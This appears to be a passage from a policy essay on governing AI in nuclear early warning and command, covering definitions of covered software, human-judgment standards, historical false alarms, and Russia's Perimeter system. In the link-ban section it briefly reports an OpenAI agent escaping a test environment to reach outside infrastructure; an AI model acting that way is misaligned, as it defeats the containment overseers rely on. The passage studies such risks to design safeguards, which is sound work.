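A definition could classify systems by function, regardless of technique. American doctrine already divides nuclear command into functions, and Shanahan lists five: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. These are too broad for a commitment on early warning and decision support. Situation monitoring includes collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces and world events, which would put a heat sensor in the same category as a model that estimates Russian intentions.

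A finer division would separate detecting an object, characterizing it, inferring what an adversary intends, and recommending a response. Threat characterization usually includes judging where an object is going, so a rule on characterization would cover the calculator, a program that applies Newton's laws. Drafters would need to exempt calculations of a path from measured position and speed. The filter belongs under characterization, because rejecting a track means judging that it is not a missile. The language model belongs under inferring intent, even if it is instructed only to summarize, because it has to choose which reports are relevant to a possible attack.

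This definition would cover a hand-written program that declares an attack, and it would still make sense after the technology changes. Diplomats could discuss it without revealing any code, since militaries already describe their software by function. The Defense Innovation Unit, for example, asked bidders for improvements in "event detection, characterization, and attribution".

That phrase also shows the weakness of the approach, because a single product will do all three jobs. A government that wanted to avoid the rule could call its false-track filter "noise reduction," which sounds like detection, and its language model a "document tool." Inferences of intent are especially easy to disguise. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context, but a program can express that judgment without mentioning politics, by coloring a track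 red or ranking it first on a list.

### What an officer can still check

Another approach would cover any software whose conclusion the recipient cannot check, in the time available, against information that does not depend on the same software. This turns the concern that Amoroso and colleagues raise into a definition.

An officer can check the trajectory calculator with a second computer that uses data from a different radar, so the calculator passes. The filter passes if it marks doubtful tracks but leaves them on the screen, where the officer can look at the raw data and disagree, but not if it removes them. The filter would reject around 170 tracks a day, which an analyst could review in about six hours at two minutes each. That would be a reasonable way to discover a faulty model, but it would come too late to help a president during an attack.

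The language model would have more difficulty passing the test, because an officer can read its paragraph in half a minute but would need far longer to read the reports behind it. After a launch from a nearby submarine, there would be little or no time for that. In a crisis that builds over several days, the same officer could read every source. Whether the rule covered the program would therefore depend on the warning time. Drafters could avoid this by basing the test on the shortest warning time for which a state plans, which would probably bring every language model in the warning chain under the rule.

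This test comes closest to the purpose of human control, but it is also the easiest to pass on paper, because a government can assert that its officers can check the machine. That assertion is even less reliable for software with a choice of settings, like the Defense Innovation Unit's engine, because a state could declare the setting in which an analyst makes the decisions and switch to the automated one when a crisis began. Only timed trials with real officers would show whether they could catch a mistake, and a foreign government would have to take the results on trust.

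### What happens if it is wrong

Finally, a commitment could cover any software whose error might contribute to a mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 American, British and French promise, which leaves "critical" actions undefined, already works this way.

The calculator and the language model would both be covered, the calculator because a bad calculation could make a test flight look like an attack on a city. The case for covering the filter is less obvious. Officers who believe the software has removed the false tracks may put more trust in whatever is left, including any it missed. A government that overlooks this effect could honestly conclude that the filter is harmless to its neighbors. It would reason that if the filter lets false tracks through, operators are no worse off than before, and that if it discards a real missile, the state loses warning time, which is a disaster for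 that state but not a cause of accidental war.

This definition is attractive because it would cover a Golden Dome program or an intelligence summary if a mistake there could travel into the nuclear chain, which is the route Shanahan fears. But nearly everything in a warning system can contribute to an error, including clocks and power supplies, so a state would have to set a threshold and would set it to suit itself. The easiest excuse for exempting a program would be dual phenomenology, because an official could argue that the second sensor would expose any single program's mistake. That argument fails once one program combines the data from both sensors, because a fault in that program can corrupt both reports at once.

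| Definition | Trajectory calculator | Learned false-track filter | Language model on evidence of attack | What it misses | Easiest way to relabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Hand-written programs that declare an attack | Copy the model into a table of rules |
| Function | Covered unless the text exempts it | Covered | Covered | Errors that start in sensing or calculation | "Noise reduction", "document tool" |
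| What an officer can check | Exempt | Covered if it hides tracks | Covered when time is short | Software that officers could check but don't | Claim that officers have time |
| Consequence of error | Covered | Arguable | Covered | Little, until states set a threshold | "Not critical, a second sensor confirms it" |

### A line by function, and what it costs

Function is the most workable basis for drawing the line. A state can apply it to software it has not built yet, a rival can discuss it without asking for source code, and public contracts and job descriptions give outsiders at least some evidence of what a program is for. A usable text might cover any software, whatever its technique, that judges what a detected object is, whether an attack is under way, what an adversary intends or how to respond. It should also cover software that removes information relevant to those judgments before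 a person has seen it, and exempt the calculation of a path from measured position and speed. This wording would cover the filter and the language model but not the calculator. A state could not exempt its filter by calling it noise reduction, because the test is whether the software removes such information.

What an officer can check is instead useful for deciding how strict the rules should be. A filter that leaves every track visible might need only a declaration, while a program that writes the first draft of an attack assessment would need much more.

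The definition would cover old software as well as new, because the programs that screen out false alarms and the radar software that picks out warheads both judge whether an object is real. The United States would have to account for systems it has run for decades. It could ask to exempt anything already in service, but Russia would ask for the same, and the exempt programs might stay in use for another 30 years, with new parts added every year.

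It would also be difficult to apply outside the warning centers. If an analyst in a regional headquarters uses a language model to draft a report, and a sentence from it reaches the missile attack conference, the model has contributed to the judgment of whether an attack is under way. No government could trace every such sentence. Shanahan proposes that American leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI (software that produces text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options. A state could do this by itself, and officers who receive the reports would know when to be careful.

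McGuire sees a more basic problem. Because automation is spreading and the Pentagon is uncomfortable with further red lines, McGuire finds nothing clear, beyond the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, that governments should say must always remain under human control. The definition proposed here does not require a new red line, since it settles only which software needs rules. Defense officials may still resist it, because once states agree on a category, other governments can propose tighter restrictions on everything in it. A military that expects this will argue for a narrow category from the start.

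Outsiders could also see much more of American programs than of Russian or Chinese ones. Peck could describe the Defense Innovation Unit's project in detail because the unit published what it wanted to buy. A rule based on what software is for would therefore let Moscow and Beijing scrutinize American programs, while Washington would depend largely on its own intelligence, or on what the other two chose to declare, to learn whether Russia or China had a similar program.

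## A standard for human judgment in attack assessment

Once governments agree which software a commitment covers, they have to decide what the people using it must be able to do. Promising that a human will be present does little to answer that question. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a chain in which AI handles every step from the satellite data to a high-confidence recommendation, and a national leader then decides whether to launch. The leader is in the loop but knows nothing about the attack except what the AI supplied. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggest that talks move on to the precise level and degree of human control.

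The wording closest to a treaty clause comes from Amoroso and colleagues, who adapted it from the Red Cross's criteria for autonomous weapons. It says decision-makers must be able to judge whether an AI system has interpreted its data correctly, form a well-informed view of its recommendations, estimate what would happen if they acted on them, and filter its advice. They wrote it for all kinds of military decision support, including target selection, so it does not explain how a warning officer could do all this in a few minutes. Other proposals supply some of that detail, though several are still questions to the Pentagon rather than finished rules.

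### What the officer would need

The most important requirement is evidence that the officer can inspect without the model. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether operators need to see only an algorithm's conclusion or also the data behind it. An officer assessing an attack needs the data to check whether the conclusion is wrong. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, count operators who double-check early-warning data among the barriers between an AI error and a nuclear launch. Nobody could read the raw signals from 6,500 events a month, so a workable rule would require each sensor's own report, such as a radar track or a satellite's launch count, on a display that the model cannot change.

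The model's output should also show how uncertain it is, starting with its wording. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that looks for signs of missile fueling. If the output is "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is a conclusion about intent. Confidence scores are harder to get right, because a score of 97% is meaningful only if someone has measured how often the model is correct when it gives that score, and there are no real cases of a large nuclear attack to measure against. The officer should therefore be able to see whether a score is based on real launches or on simulations. The same requirement should cover the disclosure of generative AI that Shanahan proposes.

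Dual phenomenology already requires confirmation from a second type of sensor. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of extending the idea to software by using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. An adversary who had learned to fool one would then have to fool the other as well.

An officer who has doubts needs the authority to withhold confirmation. Klare and Liang of the Arms Control Association would have a person carry the warning system's output into the separate system that authorizes nuclear use, which gives that person a clear point at which to stop. But this authority is worth little if using it ruins the officer's career. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that operators will be blamed if they override a machine and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the machine if they follow a bad recommendation. A standard should therefore protect officers who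 decline to confirm in good faith. It should let them withhold only their confirmation, not the report itself, because commanders are unlikely to accept a rule that lets one officer hide a real attack.

Training matters because, as Su and colleagues point out, people can trust an AI system too little as well as too much. Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect someone who has passively watched a machine for hours to notice a sudden failure and take over. They cite the Patriot air-defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. Its operators were in the loop but did not fully understand the system. Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with procedures. For warning crews, this could mean drills in which instructors plant a fault and record how many officers find it.

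Lin considers an AI application less risky if people have enough time to review its output, and contrasts choosing targets in advance with choosing them on the spot. A standard for attack assessment would have to set a specific review time, such as three minutes with both the model's conclusion and the sensors' own reports on the officer's screen before the assessment is due.

### Four false alarms

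Four well-known false alarms show what these requirements would have achieved, and where they fall short.

| Alarm | What the system reported | What people checked | Would the standard have required that check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | Whether other warning systems had detected launches | Yes |
| United States, 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | The sensors' own displays, the pattern of the numbers, other command posts | Yes for the sensors, no for the rest |
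| Soviet Union, 1983 | Five American missiles | Radar reports, and whether an attack with five missiles made sense | Yes for the radars, no for the number |
| Russia, 1995 | One rocket rising off Norway | Where the rocket was heading | Yes, by requiring enough time |

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's monitors showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States (UPI, 2019). *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, on what happened next. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems were reporting no launches. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed the live display during a computer test, and NORAD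 could not reproduce the exact failure afterward.

Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have judged this attack to be real, because a realistic exercise contains all the data that a real attack would produce. That depends on where the AI gets its data. A model that took its input from the affected computer would have made this error, but a model connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received no launch data. The officer who checks the model needs the same direct connection. NORAD also dealt with the cause by building a separate site for software tests, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

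Seven months later, on June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Crews went to their bombers and started the engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater 1980), traced the error to a faulty circuit. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a count of detected missiles, normally zero, to show that the lines were working. The circuit was replacing some zeros with 2s at random.

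Officers decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and the main submarine-warning radar sent data directly to all four major command posts as well as through NORAD. They noticed the other two clues only because they saw the false numbers themselves. A language model drafting a summary for the missile attack conference could turn the same numbers into a plausible account of an attack, and if every command post received that summary, officers could not discover the discrepancy by comparing what they had received. The standard should therefore require that officers see the original messages.

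Strategic Air Command changed its rules afterward. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack, but under the new rules the officer usually had to first compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors. The United States thus adopted a second-source rule unilaterally during the Cold War.

The danger posed by the alarms is still open to argument. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had caught the error before doing anything irrevocable. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is a much smaller step than launching a missile. But alerts carry their own danger. In 1979, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne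 command post, without the president aboard. Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers who saw such an alert might respond with one of their own, and a defense official could not rule it out. The standard should therefore cover alerts too, but less strictly. An unconfirmed warning might justify starting engines, which crews can shut down, but not taking off.

Luck also played a part. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to threaten North America. If the circuit had failed that day, officers checking the sensors would have found real missiles in flight.

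In 1983 Petrov doubted the alarm partly because, as Depp and Scharre note, the early-warning radars had not detected any missiles. The standard would have required checking the radars, but the lack of a detection proved little at first, because ground radars cannot see a missile launched from the United States until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after liftoff. An officer following the standard would have reported the attack as unconfirmed. Petrov reported a malfunction, which was correct but went further than the radar evidence alone could support. No rule could have required him to ask whether a real attack would involve only five missiles, and that reasoning could fail on another occasion, because an attacker who wanted to kill a country's leaders first might fire only a few.

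The sensor worked properly in the 1995 alarm. On January 25, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar detected what looked like a missile fired from a submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell it was not heading for Russia.

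A second sensor would not have helped much, since it would have confirmed that a real rocket was in flight. The Russians needed time, an honest statement of uncertainty such as "one rocket, destination unknown", and Norway's advance notice of the launch. That notice never reached the radar crew, and none of the requirements above would have ensured that it did. Drafters should add that the people who assess an attack must be able to see every launch notification their government has received. This would cost almost nothing, and Russia already says it will keep its existing notification arrangements.

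### What two agreeing sensors are worth

The following example uses invented figures to show how much depends on the second source being independent. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in 1,000,000. Each sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 real attacks. One sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that a given report was real would be about 99 in 10,099, or 1%.

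| Evidence | Real attacks reported | False attacks reported | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but shared software makes the second repeat the first's error half the time | 98 | 5,000 | about 2% |

If the sensors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day only once in 100 million days, so agreement is very strong evidence of an attack. If shared software makes the second sensor repeat half of the first one's errors, agreement loses nearly all its value as evidence, even though the officer still sees two sensors agree. A much smaller overlap also does damage. If the second sensor repeated one in 100 of the first one's errors, agreement would mean only an even chance of a real attack. At one in 1,000, the chance would be about 90%.

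An AI model that fuses satellite and radar data is shared software of this kind. The screen may show that two sensors have confirmed an attack when a single model interpreted the data from both. States can still use fusion, which may reveal a dim object that neither sensor could establish alone. But they should count the fused result as one source and also send each sensor's report to the officer by a route that bypasses the model.

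Depp and Scharre suggest using a pair of algorithms, which would help only to the extent that the two fail in different cases. Klare and Liang doubt that simulated data can prepare a model for real nuclear events, and two models trained on similar simulations could easily make the same mistake. A state would have to measure how often both are wrong about the same case.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If officers believe that the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, a report from a single sensor implies a chance of about 91%, even though the sensor is the same. That belief might be reasonable in a severe crisis. But it might also come from an intelligence briefing that a language model helped to write. If the briefing greatly overstated the danger, officers would be nearly certain of a report that deserved about 1% confidence. Shanahan (2026),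 in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, warns that some of the most serious nuclear risks from AI may come from its influence on what commanders believe. The duty to disclose AI's role should therefore cover the briefings that officers and leaders receive before an alarm.

Saltini and Pan would base the commitment itself on a calculation like this. They argue that rules such as keeping a human in the loop create a false sense of security, because nobody has shown how much such rules reduce the risk. They propose following the example of American nuclear power regulation, which has moved from prescribing safety features toward requiring measurable results. The regulator illustrates this approach with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whatever device opens it. Nuclear-armed states might agree, for instance, to keep the risk of an accidental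 launch below one in 10,000,000 per year. Each state would then map the sequences of failures that could lead from an AI error to a launch and estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail.

On the invented figures, a single sensor would raise about 0.04 false alarms a year. To stay under the limit, the later safeguards together could let through at most about three of every million false alarms. Three independent safeguards that each missed one error in 100 would be enough, but two would not. A state that ran two of its three safeguards on the same software might therefore exceed the limit without knowing it.

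The estimate of human reliability is the weak point, since nobody knows how often a tired officer will catch a convincing false alarm. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their methods are limited in assessing human and organizational failings. They also note that reactor regulators kept some fixed requirements partly because they could not always define a measurable result. The same combination of measurable results and fixed requirements would suit attack assessment. States could adopt the numerical limit as a goal, treat independent displays, second sources and training as safeguards, and use drills to estimate how often each safeguard fails.

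### "Meaningful human control" and Russia's objection

A standard of this kind is usually called "meaningful human control". In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian delegates have objected that the term has no agreed meaning in international law and that each state should choose its own forms of control. They are right that the term has no agreed meaning. Lin, who prefers it to "in the loop", accepts that it lacks a firm definition but values it because it makes people ask what the humans are supposed to do.

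A standard does not need the term, however. It could require each sensor's report to reach the assessing officer without passing through the software that combines the reports. A Russian colonel could tell whether a warning center complied, and the requirement contains no disputed legal concept. Russia's 2026 promise of "decisive human involvement and judgment" is no better defined than the term Russia rejects, so Moscow could present such a standard as an explanation of its existing policy.

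International law may even give Russia a reason to want a written procedure. Amoroso and colleagues point out that lawyers disagree about whether a state can be excused for using force if it honestly but mistakenly believed it was under attack. That dispute would hardly matter after a nuclear war, but it might after a smaller mistake, such as a conventional strike on a missile base in response to a false warning. The government responsible would want to show that its officers had followed a careful procedure.

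Russia's insistence on national discretion is a bigger obstacle than the vocabulary, because it could apply to any list of required displays and drills. The parachute rule is useful here. A text could require that officers be able to find a planted fault in the combined warning data before their assessment is due, and leave each government to decide how. Su and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states have different systems for authorizing nuclear use, so a single definition of human control may not fit them all. Leaving the method to each government would also reduce that difficulty.

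### Changing the alert posture instead

Some critics would say that no standard can work in a few minutes, and that states should instead change how they respond to a warning. The time budget for a missile fired from a nearby submarine supports them, leaving at most four minutes for all the steps before the president's briefing. According to the National Security Archive, Blair thought that safeguards, including confirmation that an attack was under way or had already happened, weakened once launch under attack became part of American war planning in the late 1970s.

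A state could drop launch under attack from its plans and retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. It could also lower alert levels, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles so that a launch would take hours or days. More drastically, it could give up missiles in silos, which create most of the pressure to fire early. Lin says giving them up would obviously reduce the risk from false warnings, but takes no position on whether to do it. Any of these changes would probably prevent more accidents than the best-designed warning display, because leaders who do not have to launch within minutes can wait to see whether the warheads arrive.

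Dropping launch under attack or storing warheads separately from missiles would also be harder to agree on. Rivals cannot see whether a state has dropped launch under attack from its plans, and a president could restore it quickly. Separate storage is easier to observe, but in a crisis each side might rush to put its warheads back, and the slower side would have reason to fear a first strike. China also appears to be moving toward launch on warning. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's most recent annual report on China's military mentions a December 2024 test in which China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession.

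States can combine the two approaches. A state that gave up early launch would still need reliable attack assessments, because a false alarm could lead it to send bombers into the air or move its mobile missiles out of their bases, and a rival might do the same. A state that kept early launch could build the critics' point into the standard as a default rule: if officers cannot meet the requirements in the time available, they report the attack as unconfirmed, and nobody may order a launch based on an unconfirmed report.

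The default would usually rule out launch under attack if the missile came from a nearby submarine, but would leave the option open if it came from Russian territory. American commanders would dislike the default, but it would be consistent with the existing policy of not relying on early launch.

### Feasible, negotiable, checkable

Much of the standard is feasible, because the United States adopted parts of it after the alarms of 1979 and 1980. NORAD gave its officers a display of what it was sending to other command posts, which they could not see before. GAO put the cost of replacing the faulty 46-cent chip and improving test procedures and facilities at over $16 million, which is small for a warning system. The standard would be harder to apply to future weapons. If only a model that combines many faint signals can detect a maneuvering missile, the officer may have no separate sensor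 report worth inspecting. The state would then have to treat such detections as unconfirmed or exempt them from the standard, and exemptions would multiply as these weapons made up more of the threat.

Parts of the standard are negotiable because no state would have to reveal its code or give up a weapon. Moscow has also complained about American false alarms. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters", and Washington sent a reply that one senior State Department adviser thought insulting. The default rule would be the hardest part to negotiate. It would burden the United States, which keeps much of its force on submarines, less than Russia and China, which depend more heavily on land-based missiles. Russia and China might accept the requirements on displays and training but refuse the default.

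Checking compliance would be difficult. Lin expects that no agreement limiting AI in nuclear command could be verified, because even an on-site inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a state could disguise the code's purpose. A standard for human judgment is only a little easier to check. An inspector could watch an officer find a planted fault in a drill, but could not know whether the officer would have the same displays during a real alarm. Rivals watching from outside might notice only some of the failures, such as bombers or command aircraft taking off for no apparent reason.

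But cheating would matter less here than in most arms control, because an American officer who catches a false alarm protects the United States whether or not Russian and Chinese officers work to the same standard. Lin argues that states should restrain their own use of AI to reduce its risks, without waiting for an agreement.

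## A ban on fully automated threat characterization

A standard for human judgment involves displays, drills and review times, and governments could argue over each for years. A prohibition is simpler to write because it only has to name something that software must never do by itself. But proposals often combine several prohibitions. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration that laureates and other experts adopted near Rome in July, rejects automated launch decisions and also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. That phrase would be of little use to a negotiator, since every government thinks its own integration is careful.

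At least four different prohibitions are in circulation, and a state could accept one while rejecting the rest.

### Four prohibitions

A confirmation rule would stop software from reporting an attack to a leader until a person had confirmed the report, though software could still classify objects. No government or research group appears to have proposed exactly this rule, but some have come close. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary on the laureates' text, argues that leaders must know which assessments AI generated and have the authority and time to disregard them. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins 2025) argues that decision-makers should never rely on AI alone and should always have independent sources to check it against. Both proposals would help a leader who has already received a machine's assessment,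 whereas a confirmation rule would require a person to check the assessment before it reached the leader.

A link ban would keep warning software disconnected from the systems that launch weapons. Kimball proposes it as one of several "firebreaks", which stop an automated output from leading to nuclear use without human approval. He wants AI tools for early warning to stay "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". A physical gap is stronger than a software barrier, which a fault or a capable program might get through. The European Leadership Network cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. A model could not necessarily get into nuclear command the same way, but a physical gap is still safer than promises about how a model will behave. The idea is still at an early stage. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*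 project, which it runs with the Arms Control Association and a Berkeley laboratory, was set up partly because specific recommendations had so far been "tentative and scattershot".

A targeting ban would keep AI out of the choice of what to strike. Kimball would apply it both to war plans drawn up in advance and to "adaptive" targeting, in which algorithms offer leaders new countermoves after nuclear weapons have been used. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, imagine a system that, just before launch, picks the plan most likely to get past missile defenses. They note that the same analysis could also serve as advice to people, which makes the ban hard to define.

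A retaliation ban would stop a machine from ordering a launch, and it has the widest support. Hruby and Miller conclude that automated retaliation is "highly risky and should be avoided". A 2023 bill in the US Congress would have barred federal money for using an autonomous system outside meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, according to The Verge. In August 2024, the general then leading Strategic Command said that American forces already prohibit AI from authorizing nuclear operations, but that China and Russia might not (The Washington Times, 2024). Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, goes further and calls on the nuclear powers to ban even research on semiautonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

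The differences matter because an accident could happen without breaking the most popular of these rules. If a program mistook a research rocket for an attack, and the president believed the warning and ordered a launch from a prepared plan, the state would still have complied with the retaliation, link and targeting bans. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that avoiding "Skynet", the fictional AI that seizes control of nuclear weapons, does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch.

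### A model clause and its loopholes

A first draft of the confirmation rule might read, "No report of a missile attack shall reach a national leader unless a human being has confirmed it." A government could get around this sentence in several ways.

The easiest way around the ban is nominal confirmation, in which an officer presses a key as soon as a box appears on the screen. The clause therefore has to borrow from the standard for human judgment and define confirmation as a comparison with at least one sensor report that the software has not processed. It should also require a record of who confirmed the report and what that officer saw. Otherwise a government might be unable to reconstruct a mistake. At the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by the Washington think tank CSIS, Sarah Mineiro, who was arguing for more AI in NC3, answered "No. You would not" when the moderator asked whether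 one could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to a leader's picture of events and something went wrong.

Officers could also confirm reports in advance, for example if a commander told crews at the start of a crisis to treat every track above a certain confidence score as confirmed. The clause should require officers to confirm each report separately.

Engineers will then ask what happens if nobody answers, since the officer may be dead. One design would forward the alarm after a minute of silence. This would treat silence as confirmation of an attack, even when the crew was merely confused or overloaded, which is when the check matters most. Perimeter, a Soviet backup launch system, used a similar default. In Hruby and Miller's description, launch authority passes down to officers in a bunker unless someone deactivates the system within a set period. But blocking the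 alarm until someone answers is dangerous too, because an attacker who destroyed the warning center would also keep the president from hearing about the attack. A compromise is to let software pass the alarm to another command post and call leaders to a conference without telling them that an attack is under way. A president woken by a machine will guess why, but the officers can check the sensors while the others are joining the call.

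Software could also act on the forces directly. A program that ordered mobile missiles out of their bases would not violate the first draft, because it would have reported nothing to a leader. Yet the leader might take the dispersal as evidence that an attack was real.

Finally, the first draft covers only reports, and only those about missiles. A program can also indicate an attack without issuing a report, for example by turning a symbol red. And according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Russia's nuclear doctrine has since 2024 allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data about a massive launch of "air and space attack means". A false warning about aircraft or drones could therefore be as dangerous as one about missiles.

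A version that closes these gaps might read:

> (1) Software shall not indicate to a national leader, or to anyone advising that leader on the use of nuclear weapons, that an attack by missiles, aircraft or drones is or may be under way, whether in words, numbers, colors or rankings, until an officer has confirmed that particular report. (2) To confirm a report, the officer shall compare it with at least one sensor's own report that the software has not processed. The state shall record who confirmed the report, when, and on what evidence. (3) If an officer does not answer, the report remains unconfirmed. Software may then pass the alarm to another officer and may call leaders to a conference, but may not describe the alarm as an attack. (4) If officers cannot complete the comparison in time, they shall report the alarm as unconfirmed, and nobody may order the use of nuclear weapons on the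 basis of that report. (5) Software shall not raise the alert level of nuclear forces.

The second half of paragraph 4 is the default rule from the standard for human judgment. A state could refuse it and still accept the rest. The clause does not cover AI-assisted briefings that leaders receive before an alarm, so the duty to disclose AI's role would still be needed for those.

### What Russia would have to change

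The model clause would probably require more of Russia than of the United States. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019) describes a system whose designers wanted to automate warning messages as much as possible. The system passes threat levels up the chain automatically. The operator reports through a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and can argue that it is a mistake. The model clause would instead require the operator to agree before the message reached a leader.

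The designers had a serious argument for their approach. According to Ryabikhin, they reasoned that highly qualified specialists write the decision-making algorithm and then test and improve it over years, while the operator has much less training and is subject to emotion. On this view, the confirmation rule replaces the judgment of the best experts with that of a tired lieutenant colonel. But in 1983 the specialists' system reported an attack that wasn't happening, and Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly called it a false alarm. Podvig writes that Petrov first checked for visual confirmation of the launch. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the satellite system had planned a visual channel for operators and later eliminated it, though he doesn't say when.

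Russia may be closer to compliance than this suggests. In Podvig's account, alarms go to the General Staff's command center, where a duty officer contacts the leaders once an alarm has been validated. He thinks the gravest alarms, for a "massive launch", may go there automatically, with lower-level centers evaluating them afterward. If so, the duty officer still handles the alarm before it reaches the president, though later in the chain than a person does in the United States. Russia could meet the clause by giving that officer the satellites' and radars' own reports, without changing the automatic messages below that level.

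### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is the usual example of a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. The Soviet Union built it in case an American strike killed the country's leaders before they could order retaliation.

Podvig describes how Perimeter fits into the launch procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. After a serious alarm, leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which connected the launch system but was not itself an order to fire. It also authorized a reserve command post to give that order if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. Perimeter would then fire command missiles, which radio the launch order directly to missile silos as they fly.

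Perimeter's hardware works. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) explains in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the first relayed a launch order to the second, which left its silo in Kazakhstan and flew toward Kamchatka. According to Ryabikhin, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. A translated news item on the blog Russian Defense Policy cites a retired general, Viktor Yesin, on its modernization.

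Sources disagree about whether a person at the reserve post makes a decision. Blair, who interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automated. A 2009 article in *Wired*, as summarized by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said that one man in a bunker controlled the launch button. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains contradictory testimony. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger, which would have used light, seismic and radiation sensors, but halted work on it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said that it was deployed, to be activated only in a crisis.

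Podvig relies on Soviet documents as well as interviews. They show that officials discussed switching on an automatic mode during a tense period and telling the adversary they had done so. The idea did not win enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. This is the best evidence available for the Soviet period, because documents from the time are less likely to be wrong than recollections from the 1990s. But it cannot show what a modernized Perimeter does today, and Podvig accepts that outsiders do not know how much autonomy the officers at the reserve post would have. There are reports that Perimeter runs on AI software, but Ryabikhin calls them unconfirmed.

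Most of these accounts describe people in the bunker, but they differ over whether those people can refuse to launch. Perimeter would breach a retaliation ban if the automatic mode exists, or if the crew has to carry out whatever the sensors indicate. Kimball's version of a link ban covers only AI, so it would exempt a Perimeter that ran on hand-written rules. A version covering all software would include it, unless a person at the reserve post had to carry the sensors' findings across to the launch equipment. No public account suggests that Perimeter chooses targets. It would not breach the confirmation rule either, because it waits for explosions and reports nothing to leaders, who are presumed dead. A ban on automated threat characterization would therefore not affect Perimeter, the best-known automated system in the nuclear world.

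Perimeter's defenders include two insiders, quoted from a *Wired* article in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, who said its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. If retaliation was certain, nobody in Moscow needed to fire on an ambiguous warning, and the system could "cool down all these hotheads". This is a good argument for guaranteeing retaliation, but it doesn't require a machine to give the order. Hruby and Miller describe a proposal by the retired American admiral James Winnefeld, called "decide under attack". With missiles apparently in flight, the president would decide what should happen if he or she were killed, and the military would carry out that decision only after multiple confirmed explosions and a delay of hours. Blair notes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw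 signs of nuclear explosions. If Washington asks Moscow to change Perimeter, Moscow can ask what became of that authority.

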